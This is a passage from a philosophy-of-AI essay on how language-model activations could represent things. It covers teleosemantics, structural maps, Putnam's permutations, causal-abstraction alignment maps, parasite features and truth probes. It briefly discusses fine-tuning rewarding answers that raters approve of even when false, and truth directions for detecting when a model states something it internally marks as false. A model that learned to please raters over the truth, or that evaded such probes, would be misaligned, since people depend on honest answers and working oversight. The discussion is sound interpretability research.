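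On a teleosemantic account, a state can represent something without being right very often. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that prey animals may frequently signal a predator when there is none, because a false alarm harms them much less than a missed attack. The signal still represents a predator, even if most of the alarms are false.

Ruth Millikan's version begins with a sender, a signal and a receiver that have evolved or developed to work together. Mann and Pain illustrate it with the waggle dance, which a honey bee uses to direct other bees to food. The dance's direction varies with the direction of the food, and its length varies with the distance. The watching bees' job is to find the food, and following the dance lets them do it only if there is food at the place the dance corresponds to. The presence of food there is therefore the dance's truth condition, and a dance that sends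 bees to an empty field is false. In a language model, one could treat the earlier layers as senders and the later ones as receivers, since training adjusts them together. R would then represent whatever must be true for the later layers to do their job by using R.

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin deny that this amounts to truth. Car headlights that switch on at dusk also depend on a signal, which tracks the level of light. That signal can fail, but they think guiding a response is not enough to represent how things are. Mann and Pain answer that the objection applies at most to theories that simply add a function to a correlation, such as Karen Neander's and arguably Fred Dretske's. Millikan's theory also has a rule that pairs each possible signal with a state of affairs, just as each bee dance is paired with a place. A signal is false if its paired state of affairs does not obtain.

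If internal states represent things because they were tuned to guide successful behaviour, then very simple devices have states that can be true or false. Wojciech Kryszak, in a comment on Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, objects that engineers tune industrial controllers in this way too. A teleosemanticist can accept this consequence. Representation in this sense requires neither a mind nor understanding, and Coelho Mollo and Millière do not claim that language models have either.

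*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) sets two conditions for an internal state to refer to a particular thing. The state must have an appropriate causal and informational relation to the thing, and a history of selection must have given the state the function of carrying that information. Text written by people who live in the world can supply the relation. The second condition is harder to meet, because a model trained to predict the next token is selected for matching the text, regardless of the events the text describes.

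Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on fine-tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. In one common procedure, people rank several answers to the same prompt by standards such as truthfulness. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict their rankings, and developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This training tends to preserve states that help produce true answers. If it preserved R because R helped the model answer questions about the Latvian capital, then R's appearance while the model processes a text about Monroe County is a mistake.

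They are more tentative about models that have only learned to predict text. The clearest case is a board game, where tracking the position helps the network predict the next move, as it did for Othello-GPT. In 2023 they also suggested that a prompt can give a model a temporary function. For example, if the prompt lists a few colour names with their numerical codes, the model's function is to match colours to codes until the conversation ends.

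On this account, a camera or a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model's internal states to refer to things in the world. A language model that sends commands to a robot through a separate controller gains no new reference by doing so, because nothing selected its internal states for their effect on the robot's success. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish such models from newer systems, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, that learn from images, language and movements together. In these systems, training preserves at least some internal states because they help the robot act successfully.

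### Did training select for truth or for approval?

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* applies teleosemantics to language models and reaches a different conclusion. It argues that before fine-tuning, a model's activations represent statistics about which words tend to appear together, and that fine-tuning shifts them towards representing human beliefs. R helped the model predict texts about Riga, but it would have helped just as much if those texts had all been chapters of a novel about an imaginary city.

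Suppose that during fine-tuning all the raters use the faulty atlas that places Riga in Estonia, and prefer answers that say Riga is in Estonia. Training will then favour a state, E, that makes the model give this answer. If the function of E is to help the model answer truthfully, E represents Riga as being in Estonia, and is false. If its function is to help the model say what the raters believe, E represents that the raters believe Riga is in Estonia, and is true.

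There is good reason to think that training selected the model's answers for approval rather than truth. True answers do better on the whole only because raters can often recognise them, and a model that repeats the raters' mistake gets the same reward as for a true answer. Natural selection also works through indirect cues. A frog's eye responds to small dark moving shapes, and we can still say that it represents flies. But a frog that swallows a lead pellet gets no food from it, and I find no comparable disadvantage for a model that gives a false answer the raters accept.

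Coelho Mollo and Millière can also reply by appealing to the developers' purpose. Artefacts get functions from the people who design them, and the developers told the raters to reward truthful answers. Similarly, a map based on a bad survey is a false map of the country, not a true map of the surveyor's beliefs. This reply makes the content of E depend on what people intended, but not in the way Harnad wanted to avoid. His problem was about meaning that exists only while someone interprets the symbols, which Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish from meaning that people help to bring about but that no longer needs an interpreter.

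The challenge is weaker where the reward doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, as when a model is rewarded for writing a program that passes its tests, or a robot for picking up a cup. States selected in that way are better candidates for representing programs and cups than E is for representing where Riga is. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* also argues that a system can understand things without states directed at the world, so even if the paper is right about E, it doesn't follow that models are incompetent about geography.

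Ruyant also concludes that language models don't represent the world directly, but he starts by treating the whole model as something people use to learn about something else, like a city map or a physicist's model of a pendulum. On the view he favours, norms of appropriate use determine what the model represents. Someone who tries to find their way around Brussels with a map of Lisbon is misusing it, because it is a map of Lisbon whatever they intend. Ruyant thinks people similarly misuse a language model when they take its output as a description of the world. When a model completes "Venus is a" with "planet", he takes the output to stand for the English word "planet", not for a kind of astronomical object.

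One of his reasons is that many tokens are only pieces of words. Some models split "undesired" into "und", "es" and "ired", and such pieces don't correspond to parts of anything in the world. But the letters in a printed atlas don't correspond to parts of cities either, and the atlas is still about cities. The argument also concerns inputs and outputs, so it doesn't settle what R represents, because R can depend on a whole name and everything before it.

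### A map that the system uses

Teleosemantics explains what a state is supposed to track, but says little about how the states for Riga, Tallinn and Vilnius fit together. Another family of theories starts from structural correspondence. There must be a way f of pairing internal states with things so that relations among the states match relations among the things. For example:

a is further along some direction than b if and only if f(a) is further north than f(b)

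Matches of this kind are easy to find. Take three activations whose values on one dimension are 0.2, 1.7 and 5. The values increase from south to north if we pair them with Vilnius, Riga and Tallinn, and with distance from the sun if we pair them with Mercury, Venus and Earth. If a theory required only such a match, almost any state would represent almost anything.

Nicholas Shea and others therefore add that the system must exploit the correspondence. In a summary by Jonny Lee and Daniel Calder, which Williams quotes, this means that the system has a task, the outcome depends on a component that resembles things relevant to the task, and success depends on how close the resemblance is. The standard example is place cells in the rat hippocampus. Each cell is most active at a particular location, and cells for adjacent places tend to excite each other strongly. In several models of route planning,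 the brain uses these connections to find the shortest route to a goal. If the connections link cells for two places that have a wall between them, the map they form is wrong and the rat runs into the wall.

Researchers have found correspondences in language models too. Williams describes work by Mostafa Abdou and colleagues, who gave models prompts that mentioned different colours and compared the resulting activations. Similar colours tended to produce similar activations, though the match was modest. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark used linear probes to read the dates of events and the locations of places from the activations of LLaMA-2 and Pythia. The activations for events were ordered by date along a direction. So R could well have a position on some internal map.

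Williams warns that such a match may be a coincidence, or a by-product of a match with something else. Writers often mention neighbouring cities together, so the statistics of text partly resemble geography. A network that learned only those statistics might also have states that resemble geography, without using the resemblance for anything.

The theory fits a rat running through a maze more easily than a language model, which only takes in and produces text. If the model succeeds by producing the right words, it is hard to see how its task could depend on the position of Riga. Williams considers it a real empirical possibility that text-only models still represent the world, provided that their correspondences with the world explain how they succeed at suitable tasks. Some text tasks look suitable, since the right answer to "Is Riga north of Vilnius?" depends on where the cities are, even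 though the answer is a word.

Researchers could move R along the direction for latitude until it lies south of Vilnius. If the model also described Riga as warmer and farther from Tallinn, it would be using the map. This result would not show whether the map is of places or of words, since texts about southern cities also mention warm weather. A better test would use pairs of villages that never appear together in the training data. If the model estimated the distances between them accurately, and did worse when researchers disturbed their positions on the map, then the geography would explain more of its success than any record of which names occur together.

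The theory also cannot determine by itself what R represents in the passage about Monroe County. If the model uses R to estimate the distance from Rochester, it will be wrong by thousands of kilometres. R might be a well-placed marker for the Latvian city that has appeared in the wrong text, or a badly placed marker for the American town. The arrangement of the markers alone does not determine which it is, because that depends on how f pairs R with a place. According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, accounts of structural representation therefore also rely on causal and historical relations.

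### Success and interpretation

In the example about Mary, who got to the party because she had the right address, truth seemed to explain success. Success semantics instead uses success to define truth. Frank Ramsey suggested the idea in the 1920s, and J. T. Whyte developed it later. On this view, a person's belief and desires together lead to actions, and the belief's truth condition is whatever has to be the case for those actions to succeed. Mary's belief is true if the party is at 1001 Northside Avenue, because then going there gets her to the party. If her belief is false, acting on it fails unless she is lucky.

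Suppose a user asks a model to book a hotel near Riga, meaning the town in New York. R appears and the model books a room in Latvia. The booking would have been right only if the user had meant the Latvian capital, so R's truth condition here is that the user meant the Latvian capital, and R is false. But this measures success by the user's satisfaction. Ramsey and Whyte defined success by the desires of whoever has the belief, and it is unclear whether a language model has any. If its aim were to get a high rating, E would succeed whenever the raters believed that Riga was in Estonia, and the dispute about approval and truth would arise again.

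*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) examines whether language models are disposed to act in ways that would justify crediting them with beliefs and desires. It finds that their behaviour in games suggests the necessary kind of planning, but the evidence is not decisive. Models now act much more through tools, and Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that this makes it harder to say what the content belongs to, since a system may combine several models with external memory and a planner. If the booking system keeps "Riga, Latvia" in a file and looks it up before each purchase, success depends on the file as well as on R.

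Donald Davidson started from how someone could interpret a stranger's language without a dictionary or translator. The interpreter observes which sentences the stranger accepts and in what circumstances. She then looks for truth conditions that make the stranger mostly right and fairly consistent, a policy philosophers call charity. In Davidson's view, the stranger's sentences and beliefs mean what such an interpreter could work out with enough evidence.

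On this view, a statement is a mistake if the best interpretation still leaves it false, because making it true would require worse errors elsewhere. Suppose the model usually distinguishes the two Rigas but once recommends a Latvian museum to a visitor in Monroe County. The best interpretation is that it has mixed them up, not that it uses "Riga" in a strange sense. R has no content of its own here and matters only because it contributes to the behaviour the interpreter has to make sense of.

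Davidson's approach is hard to apply to language models because they write sentences that they don't rely on elsewhere, as when a model plays a schoolboy who is hopeless at geography. An interpreter who assumed the model accepted all of these sentences would get a very confused picture. The principle of charity may also leave several interpretations equally good, which is why David Lewis preferred those that use more natural properties. Part of Harnad's question also makes no sense on Davidson's approach, because any meaning must be one that some possible interpreter could discover.

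### Many connections instead of one

The theories so far have tried to connect R with one thing, the city or something close to it. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, calls treating reference as a link between one word and one object "referential atomism". Rhee suggests that words refer through a referential profile, a structured set of descriptions, memories, inferences, uses and ways of correcting mistakes that converge on something. A person's profile for Riga might include the smell of the market and an argument with a tram conductor. A language model has had neither experience, but it can learn the connections that such experiences leave in what people write.

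The city affects the model indirectly, by shaping what people do and therefore what they write. Training turns patterns in their writing into weights, which shape the activations. On this account, R would be part of a profile spread over many numbers, some of which also contribute to the profiles of other things. In a conversation about Rochester, other parts of the context should bring up the profile of the New York town instead, much as a model can distinguish Paris, France, from Paris, Texas. Rhee claims only that models may have this derivative kind of reference, without human understanding.

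A profile explains better than a single link how the model selects the right Riga, but it is less clear how a profile could determine what counts as a mistake. Much of a person's profile for Peano may be false, and the person can still refer to him. Luke, for example, refers to Peano even though he wrongly believes that Peano proved arithmetic incomplete. So something has to determine what a profile is about before any part of it can count as false. Rhee accepts that a history of use connects a word with its referent, and offers profiles to explain how the right connections become active in context. But if the history determines the referent, the profile mainly explains how the model keeps track of it.

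### Where the theories disagree

The state E, which makes the model answer "Estonia" after training with the faulty atlas, shows how far apart the theories can be.

| Theory | When E is true | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation alone | The text raises the question of which country Riga is in | True |
| Teleosemantics, if training selected for truth | Riga is in Estonia | False |
| Teleosemantics, if training selected for approval | The raters believe that Riga is in Estonia | True |
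| Exploited structure, if the map is of places | Riga lies among the Estonian cities | False |
| Success semantics, if success is a journey that gets to Riga | Riga is in Estonia | False |
| Interpretation, if the model is otherwise sensible about Riga | Riga is in Estonia | False |

An experiment could test whether E is about Riga or about the raters. Researchers could tell the model that a new survey has found Riga in Latvia, but that the raters still use the old atlas. If E is about where Riga is, and the model trusts the survey, E should weaken and the model should stop planning journeys to Estonia. If E is about the raters, it should stay the same, because their opinion hasn't changed. Telling the model instead that the raters have changed their minds would be less useful, because other people's opinions are also evidence about where Riga is.

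This experiment bears directly on the theories that rely on success and interpretation, because it examines how the model uses E. For teleosemantics it is only indirect evidence, since a state can acquire one function and later behave as though it had another. Suppose two developers train models that end up with the same weights, one by rewarding whatever raters approved of and the other by rewarding only journeys that reached the right city. Under teleosemantics, the same activation can have different truth conditions in the two models. No experiment on the finished networks could reveal the difference, so an investigator would need the training records.

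Coelho Mollo and Millière think a theory of content for networks should help predict what happens when researchers change a state. In principle, the training history adds nothing to such predictions once the weights are known exactly, but in practice nobody can work out everything a large model will do from its weights, so the history can still help. For example, an investigator who knows that the raters used the faulty atlas can check which other cities it misplaces and test the model on those first.

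## When many interpretations fit a model equally well, what rules out the wrong ones?

An investigator who has tested a model on hundreds of cities may arrive at a complete interpretation, in which one activation stands for Riga, another for Tallinn, and a certain pattern for one place being in another. Even if this interpretation explains everything the model does, its fit is no reason to prefer it to a very different interpretation that fits equally well.

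### Whatever fits the theory best

Nobody can point at an electron, so physicists gave the word "electron" its meaning mostly by making claims with it. Frank Ramsey suggested replacing such words with variables. If T(electron, proton) is everything a theory claims about electrons and protons, Ramsey's version is

for some x and some y, T(x, y)

David Lewis used this idea to explain what the words refer to. On his proposal, "electron" and "proton" denote the pair that satisfies T(x, y), or the pair that comes closest to satisfying it if the theory contains some mistakes. Lewis reversed Tarski's procedure by assuming that the theory is mostly true and working out the denotations from that.

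David Lewis compared a theory to a detective's story in which X, Y and Z conspire to murder Mr Body. The letters refer to whichever three people did what the story describes. One could interpret a network in the same way, so that the state R stands for whatever makes most of the model's uses of R correct. A familiar weakness of this approach is that the best fit can be the wrong referent. Gödel is the man who best fits Luke's beliefs about Peano, but those beliefs are still about Peano. A bigger problem is that no activation in a network has a meaning known in advance, whereas the detective's listeners already understand "conspire", "murder" and "Mr Body". An interpreter of a network therefore has to work out the meanings of all the activations at once.

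### Swapping Riga and Tallinn

Hilary Putnam argued that solving for the whole interpretation at once never gives a unique answer if there is more than one thing to talk about. In the world of two cities and two countries, we can get a second interpretation that fits equally well by swapping Riga and Tallinn throughout the usual one, both in what the names denote and in the pairs that stand in the relation.

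| Expression | Usual interpretation | Swapped interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "Riga" | Riga | Tallinn |
| "Tallinn" | Tallinn | Riga |
| "Latvia" | Latvia | Latvia |
| "Estonia" | Estonia | Estonia |
| "is in" | (Riga, Latvia), (Tallinn, Estonia) | (Tallinn, Latvia), (Riga, Estonia) |

On the swapped interpretation, the names in "Riga is in Latvia" denote Tallinn and Latvia. The pair (Tallinn, Latvia) is on the new list, so the sentence is still true. "Tallinn is in Latvia" is now about the pair (Riga, Latvia), which is not on the new list, so it is still false. "Everything is in something" also stays false, because Latvia still isn't in anything.

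The same holds for every sentence of the language. Let h be the function that swaps the two cities and leaves the countries alone. An assignment satisfies a formula on the usual interpretation if and only if applying h to all its objects gives an assignment that satisfies the formula on the swapped interpretation. For "s is in t", this is true because we applied h to both the names and the pairs. "Not" and "and" only combine earlier results. "For every x" still covers all four objects after the swap, in a different order. Any other rearrangement of the objects would also have worked. Four objects have 24 arrangements, which give 24 interpretations with the same true sentences, and ten objects have more than 3.6 million.

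It might seem that the swapped interpretation gets the right truth values only by luck, and that we would notice if Riga became part of Estonia. That would be so if "is in" stood for a fixed list of pairs. But it can stand for a relation instead, which we can call in*:

x is in* y if and only if h(x) is in h(y)

Tallinn is in* Latvia exactly when Riga is in Latvia. So the sentence "Riga is in Latvia" is true in the same situations on the swapped interpretation as on the usual one. It keeps its truth condition as well as its truth value, even though "Riga" now denotes Tallinn.

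Donald Davidson accepted this conclusion but considered it harmless, because only whole sentences are tested against the evidence. He has a point if we only want to know whether a model's statements are true. But the permutation is a problem for anyone who wants to say that R is about Riga, or who, like Field, hopes to explain the truth of sentences by what their words denote.

### Structure alone says how many things there are

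Bertrand Russell once held that physics reveals only the structure of the unobserved world, meaning the pattern of relations among its parts. In 1928, the mathematician Max Newman objected that we would then know almost nothing about that world.

Suppose someone claims that there are four things, and that some relation links the first to the second and the third to the fourth, and links nothing else. This is the structure of the little world of cities and countries. The claim is also true of a cup, a spoon, a plate and a fork, because in logic any set of ordered pairs counts as a relation, and (cup, spoon) and (plate, fork) together make one. In fact, it is true of any four things, since 12 of their 65,536 sets of ordered pairs have the required structure.

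This is why it was easy to match three activations with either the Baltic capitals or the planets. It is also a more serious problem than the permutation. If "is in" just stands for those two pairs of tableware, then "Riga is in Latvia" has nothing to do with geography and would stay true if Latvia ceased to exist.

Newman's objection applies to Ramsey's version of a theory when variables replace all of its predicates. If "is in" keeps its ordinary meaning, the tableware no longer fits, because the cup is not in the spoon. An interpreter therefore needs some constraint besides the pattern.

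### Causes, natural properties and "just more theory"

Causal theories of content provide one way to rule out wrong interpretations. People's use of "Riga" originates with the city of Riga, not Tallinn, so an interpretation that swaps the two cities is wrong.

Putnam answered that this is "just more theory". Suppose we also require the sentence "Riga caused people to use the name 'Riga'" to be true. We can reinterpret "caused" in the same way as "is in", and the sentence will be true on the swapped interpretation too. The same happens with any other sentence we add about how words get their reference.

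Lewis replied that this mistakes what the constraint requires. The causal theorist requires the city itself to stand in the causal relation to the name. It isn't enough that a sentence saying so is true on some interpretation. Similarly, a border guard who requires a passport won't accept the sentence "I have a passport", however the traveller interprets it. Lewis's reply seems right, and it means that Putnam's argument doesn't show that reference is indeterminate. But his reply doesn't show which constraint is correct.

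Lewis himself appealed to eligibility. He thought that some properties and relations are more natural than others, in that they mark real similarities among things, and so make better referents. The best interpretation is the one that best combines fit and naturalness. Being in a place is a fairly natural relation, but in* is less natural because it treats two cities differently from everything else for no reason.

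The length of a definition depends on the language one starts from, so the longer definition of in* doesn't show that it is less natural. Somebody who had grown up with in* could define our relation in the same roundabout way, by saying that x is in y if and only if h(x) is in* h(y). Lewis therefore needs naturalness to be a feature of the world, which many philosophers consider a serious drawback.

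### What a text can fix

Suppose a learner receives every true sentence of the four-object language and nothing else. It can work out that the relation holds for exactly two pairs of objects, and it can work out which names are paired. But it cannot choose among the 24 interpretations, because they all make the same sentences true.

By reading assertions, a system can still learn a good deal about how expressions relate to one another. Merrill and colleagues (2021) studied which semantic relations it can learn this way. In arithmetic, for example, a learner that reads "3 + 4 = 7" and "9 − 2 = 7" can group "3 + 4" with "9 − 2" without knowing that either stands for the number seven.

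This works because "3 + 4" has the same value wherever it occurs. Wu and colleagues (2023) study such context-independent denotations, which are much less common in English. "The capital" denotes different cities in different conversations. Even "Riga" and "the capital of Latvia", which denote the same city, are not always interchangeable. If Anna doesn't know that Riga is the capital of Latvia, she may believe that Riga is north of Vilnius without believing that the capital of Latvia is. A learner that swapped the two phrases everywhere would turn a true report of her beliefs into a false one.

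Liu and colleagues (2024) treat the meaning of a text u as a distribution over its continuations, the function that gives each possible continuation t its probability P(t given u). Two texts mean the same, in this sense, if the model gives each continuation the same probability after either text. Such a distribution could also reflect entailment. Roughly speaking, anything that can sensibly follow "Anna is in Riga" can also follow "Anna is in Latvia", but "She is staying in Liepāja" can follow only the second.

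None of this settles reference, however. One sentence entails another if the second is true in every situation in which the first is. If we swap the cities and interpret "in" as in*, each sentence keeps its truth value in every situation, so all the entailments stay the same. A model that had learned the entailments of English perfectly would therefore fit both interpretations. Probabilities of continuations relate strings to strings, so they cannot distinguish the interpretations either. The interpretations differ in how the word "Riga" came to be in the text. An externalist can appeal to that history, but the strings don't contain it.

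### Matching a network with an algorithm

Researchers who study the insides of networks face a version of the same problem. They would like to say that a network solves a task by a certain algorithm and that particular activations hold the algorithm's variables. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, discuss a task in which a child or a network receives a pair of shapes and a pair of faces. The answer is "yes" if both pairs match or if neither does. One algorithm for this has two intermediate variables:

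- B1 is true if the shapes match.
- B2 is true if the faces match.
- The answer is "yes" if B1 and B2 have the same value.

Suppose the shapes match and the faces differ. Then B1 is true, B2 is false, and the answer is "no". If we overwrite B2 with its value from another input, where the faces match, the answer changes to "yes", even though the original faces still differ. Researchers can do the same to a network by copying the part of the activation that supposedly holds B2 from one input to another. If every such exchange has the same effect on the network's answer as on the algorithm's, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network.

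Networks seldom store a variable in its own group of neurons. Researchers therefore use an alignment map, an invertible function φ that translates an activation into new coordinates, some of which they assign to B2. They apply φ to the activations for both inputs, copy the B2 coordinates from the second input to the first, and convert the result back into an activation with φ⁻¹. Distributed alignment search finds φ by training it to make the network's answers after these exchanges agree with the algorithm's. The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of exchanges after which the answers agree. In the network that Geiger and colleagues discuss, no groups of neurons matched the variables, but a simple rotation of the activations revealed them.

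An alignment map redescribes the network's states and the interventions on them together, much as Putnam's swap changes the names and the pairs together. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) shows that an abstraction carries over to a model redescribed in this way. A further requirement is that each concept have its own block of the learned coordinates.

### Any algorithm fits any network

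Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if φ can be any invertible function at all. They proved that every algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of every network that meets five conditions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
2. No two inputs produce the same activation at any layer, so no information about the input gets lost.
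3. At every layer, each possible output has some activation that would produce it.
4. The network is large enough for the algorithm's variables to fit into it in the right order, with at least one neuron left over in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

The result covers interventions that use values from real inputs, the kind researchers normally perform. Its conditions are fairly mild, and Sutter and colleagues proved that transformers almost surely meet the second one before training, if one ignores numerical rounding.

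Roughly, the theorem holds because φ can carry out the algorithm's computation itself if the activation preserves everything about the input. φ can recover the input, calculate B2 and store the result in a separate coordinate. After an exchange, φ⁻¹ can compute the answer that the algorithm would give and return an activation that makes the network give it, even if the network itself has never compared two faces.

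Geiger and colleagues point out that this strengthens an older argument. Putnam and John Searle had argued that, on naive accounts of implementation, implementing a computation is trivial. Philosophers had hoped to avoid this result by requiring a physical system to have the right causes and effects, as well as pass through the right sequence of states. The theorem shows that implementation can still be trivial when causes and effects are included.

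Sutter and colleagues also trained alignment maps on real networks. In one task, Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters had to complete sentences such as "Anna and Peter found a coin. Peter gave it to", where the right answer is "Anna". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the names before the missing one are in the order A, B, A or A, B, B. The two smallest models never learned the task, but the researchers could still align them with the algorithm. Non-linear maps reached 100 per cent on models with random, untrained weights.

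The theorem doesn't cover these models, because it assumes that the network solves the task. Presumably the map, rather than the network, had learned to solve it from a million training examples. However, when the researchers repeated the experiment with five separately trained versions of the 410-million-parameter model, they found no good alignment for one of them, possibly because the map's training had gone badly.

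In a simpler network that compared pairs of vectors, complex maps scored above 80 per cent before the network was trained. But no map got far beyond 50 per cent for an algorithm that first copies one of the vectors. In a follow-up test, the map could fit 1,000 examples of that algorithm almost perfectly, but not 1.28 million. A map can therefore exist without being feasible to learn, which makes the problem a little less severe in practice than the theorem suggests.

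### Are linear maps safer?

The obvious remedy is to allow only linear alignment maps, which compute weighted sums. This restriction is based on how networks compute, not on the interpreter's taste. A network's next layer typically starts by computing weighted sums itself, so information that a linear map can extract is also easy for the network to use. Naturalness then has a fairly concrete meaning, which it lacked in Lewis's account. A variable is natural for a network if the network's own operations can readily pick it out.

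Sutter and colleagues tested linear maps on networks whose algorithm they knew. The task was to decide whether a formula about three statements P, Q and S is true, and one can calculate it in two ways:

(P and Q) or (Q and S)

Q and (P or S)

The two calculations always give the same truth value, but their intermediate steps differ. The researchers trained one network to store the first calculation's intermediate results in its second layer, and another network to store the second calculation's results there. At that layer, linear maps fitted the right algorithm perfectly, but reached only about 75 per cent for the wrong algorithm in the first network and 65 per cent in the second. Non-linear maps fitted both algorithms almost equally well. So linear maps can identify the right interpretation where the outputs alone cannot. However, the training had put the variables into fixed groups of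 neurons, where a linear map would easily find them, so the result doesn't show that networks normally store their variables this way. Some evidence suggests that they don't always, in which case a linear map could miss a variable that is there.

Linear maps can also find variables that the network does not use. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, illustrate this with the absurd rule that a masculine subject takes a singular verb and a feminine one a plural verb, as in "the woman are". Here is a small version of their construction. Let g be −1 for a masculine subject and 1 for a feminine one, and suppose that the network makes no use of g. It chooses a plural verb if a second number n is above 0, and n is −1 for every singular subject. Now take the alignment map

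u = g + n, v = g

which is linear and invertible, since n = u − v. "The man" has u = −2 and v = −1, while "the woman" has u = 0 and v = 1. If we copy u from "the woman" to "the man", we get u = 0 and v = −1, so n = 1, and the network chooses "are". Gender now appears to control the verb. In fact, the map has taken a number that records gender and used it to push another number that controls the verb.

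The researchers found such "parasite features" in real language models, using rotations followed by a linear map on two coordinates. In Llama-3.1-8B, they found what looked like a variable for carrying the one in sums such as 38 + 45. Changing it could lower the answer by ten, as one would expect if the carry were missing. But when the researchers removed the two dimensions involved, the model's accuracy on addition only fell from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, so it hardly needed them. This is strong evidence that the model doesn't use them to carry, but not proof, because models can sometimes compensate for a missing part. Rotations alone did not reliably align either task, though the researchers proved that they can also produce parasite features under stricter conditions.

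### Penalties, controls and new cases

Another approach is to allow complex maps but penalise them, for example by subtracting a fixed amount from a map's score for each layer. Suppose a non-linear map with eight layers scores 100 and a linear one, which has none, scores 90. With a penalty of one point per layer, the non-linear map wins by 92 to 90, but with two points it loses by 84 to 90. Nobody has a principled way to set the penalty. Researchers who worked with probes argued about the same trade-off for years without resolving it.

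The complexity of the maps still seems to be informative. In the largest Pythia model, the maps needed for a perfect score became simpler as training went on, and the scores of linear maps followed the model's accuracy fairly closely. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them towards linear maps, but that they cannot turn the intuition into an argument. But linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, which suggests that even they can learn part of the task.

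Control tasks, which John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced for probes, measure how well a method can do without relying on what the network has learned. The probe is trained on arbitrary labels, for instance with each word assigned to a random category. If it does as well on these as on the real labels, its success on the real ones is uninformative. An untrained network is a useful control for the same reason. Non-linear maps scored perfectly on untrained Pythia models, so a perfect score with such a map is weak evidence about what a network has learned. But these controls would probably not expose a parasite feature, since the map in the gender example memorised nothing and relied on a real difference in the activations.

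Testing on unseen cases has more independent support. When Sutter and colleagues trained the map on one set of names and tested it on another, they could no longer align the untrained Pythia model, even with complex maps. On the trained model, non-linear maps still scored perfectly and linear ones fairly well. Geiger and colleagues also cite work in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how models would behave on altered versions of a task, such as one with a price in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars. These predictions could have failed, and there would be no reason to expect accurate ones from an interpretation that only summarised the earlier data.

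Still, the parasite features also worked on sentences and sums held back from training. To accept a variable with some confidence, we therefore need to show at least that it keeps its role in new cases and that the network does worse without it.

### What interventions add

Putnam's permutation changes nothing that anyone could observe. All 24 interpretations of the four-object language fit perfectly, and adding sentences doesn't help. But an intervention is an event, and what the network does afterwards doesn't depend on how we interpret the word "cause". If researchers decide in advance which activations to exchange, and the network's answer then differs from the one an interpretation predicts, that interpretation has failed. Researchers using linear maps could reject a calculation this way even though it always gave the right output.

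The advantage disappears if one can choose the interventions after the fact. With an unrestricted alignment map, one can redefine "changing B2" until the results fit, just as in* redefines being in a place. Geiger and colleagues give an example in which setting one variable of an algorithm to false means replacing two separate mechanisms in the circuit and making one of them depend on different inputs. They are still inclined to say that the circuit implements the algorithm, because researchers can use the map to control it. But they think a good explanation is missing, since that would also have to predict what the system does with new inputs or after further training. They leave open which alignment maps are suitable and expect the answer to vary with the system and the task.

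Preferring the interpretation with the best fit also makes it hard to say that a network is ever wrong. Suppose a network follows the algorithm for shapes and faces except that it treats one particular pair of different faces as the same. We would naturally say that its B2 misrepresents those faces. But a rival algorithm, whose variable is true if the faces match or are that particular pair, fits the network perfectly. Avoiding this version of the disjunction problem requires preferring a simpler algorithm that fits slightly less well. Geiger and colleagues suggest that this preference may be justified if the simpler algorithm predicts more, or if the larger system treats the odd response as an error and tends to correct it.

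Even if researchers agreed on a single algorithm, they would still need to know what its variables represent. Geiger and colleagues assume that the inputs and outputs already have content. B2 is about faces because the inputs it compares represent faces, and the same algorithm would work for arrows. The same problem arises for a model that looks up which country a city is in. Interventions may show that it stores the city in one place and the country in another, and that it uses both to answer. But suppose we swap Riga and Tallinn throughout the interpretation and replace "in" with in*, a relation that pairs Tallinn with Latvia and Riga with Estonia. Every intervention then has the same result as before. Ruling out the swap requires something outside the network, such as the causal history that connects the input "Riga" with the city.

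## Does a model carry an internal marker of which statements are true?

Swapping Riga and Tallinn throughout an interpretation leaves the truth value of every sentence unchanged. Researchers therefore don't need to settle which city each of a network's states is about before asking whether the network separates true sentences from false ones. If it does, it may have a truth direction, a direction in activation space along which true and false statements separate. Researchers could use this direction to detect when a model writes something that it internally marks as false.

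A network trained to predict text might also keep track of truth. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) argue in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that the goal of a training process doesn't determine how a system achieves it. Natural selection favoured people who had surviving children, and people track the truth about many things because that helps. Similarly, a network may be better at continuing an encyclopedia article if it distinguishes facts from falsehoods, but whether networks do so is an empirical question.

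### How to train and test a truth probe

A truth probe takes an activation and returns a score for how likely the sentence is to be true. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, follow a typical procedure:

1. Collect statements with known truth values. Their simplest set has 1,594 sentences like "The city of Paris is in France", half of them true.
2. Run the language model on each statement and record the activation at one layer for the last token, which is the full stop. By then the network has had a chance to bring in information from the whole sentence.
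3. Subtract the average activation from each of these, which leaves only the differences among statements.
4. On 1,116 of the statements, adjust a list of weights w until 1 / (1 + exp(−w·h)) is close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones, where h is the activation from step 3. The vector w is the truth direction.
5. Test the probe on the other 478 statements, and then on statements about other subjects or with a different structure.

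The language model's weights stay fixed throughout, and the probe receives only the activation, not the sentence. A simpler method replaces step 4: it subtracts the average activation of the false statements from the average activation of the true ones and uses the difference as the truth direction.

A small example shows why step 5 matters most. Suppose activations contain only two numbers. The first is 1 if the city and the country in the sentence belong together and −1 if they don't. The second is 1 if the sentence contains "not" and 0 otherwise. If we train a probe on the first two sentences below by subtracting averages, we get w = (1, 0) − (−1, 0) = (2, 0).

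| Statement | Activation | Truth value | Score w·h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riga is in Latvia | (1, 0) | True | 2 |
| Riga is in Estonia | (−1, 0) | False | −2 |
| Riga is not in Latvia | (1, 1) | False | 2 |
| Riga is not in Estonia | (−1, 1) | True | −2 |

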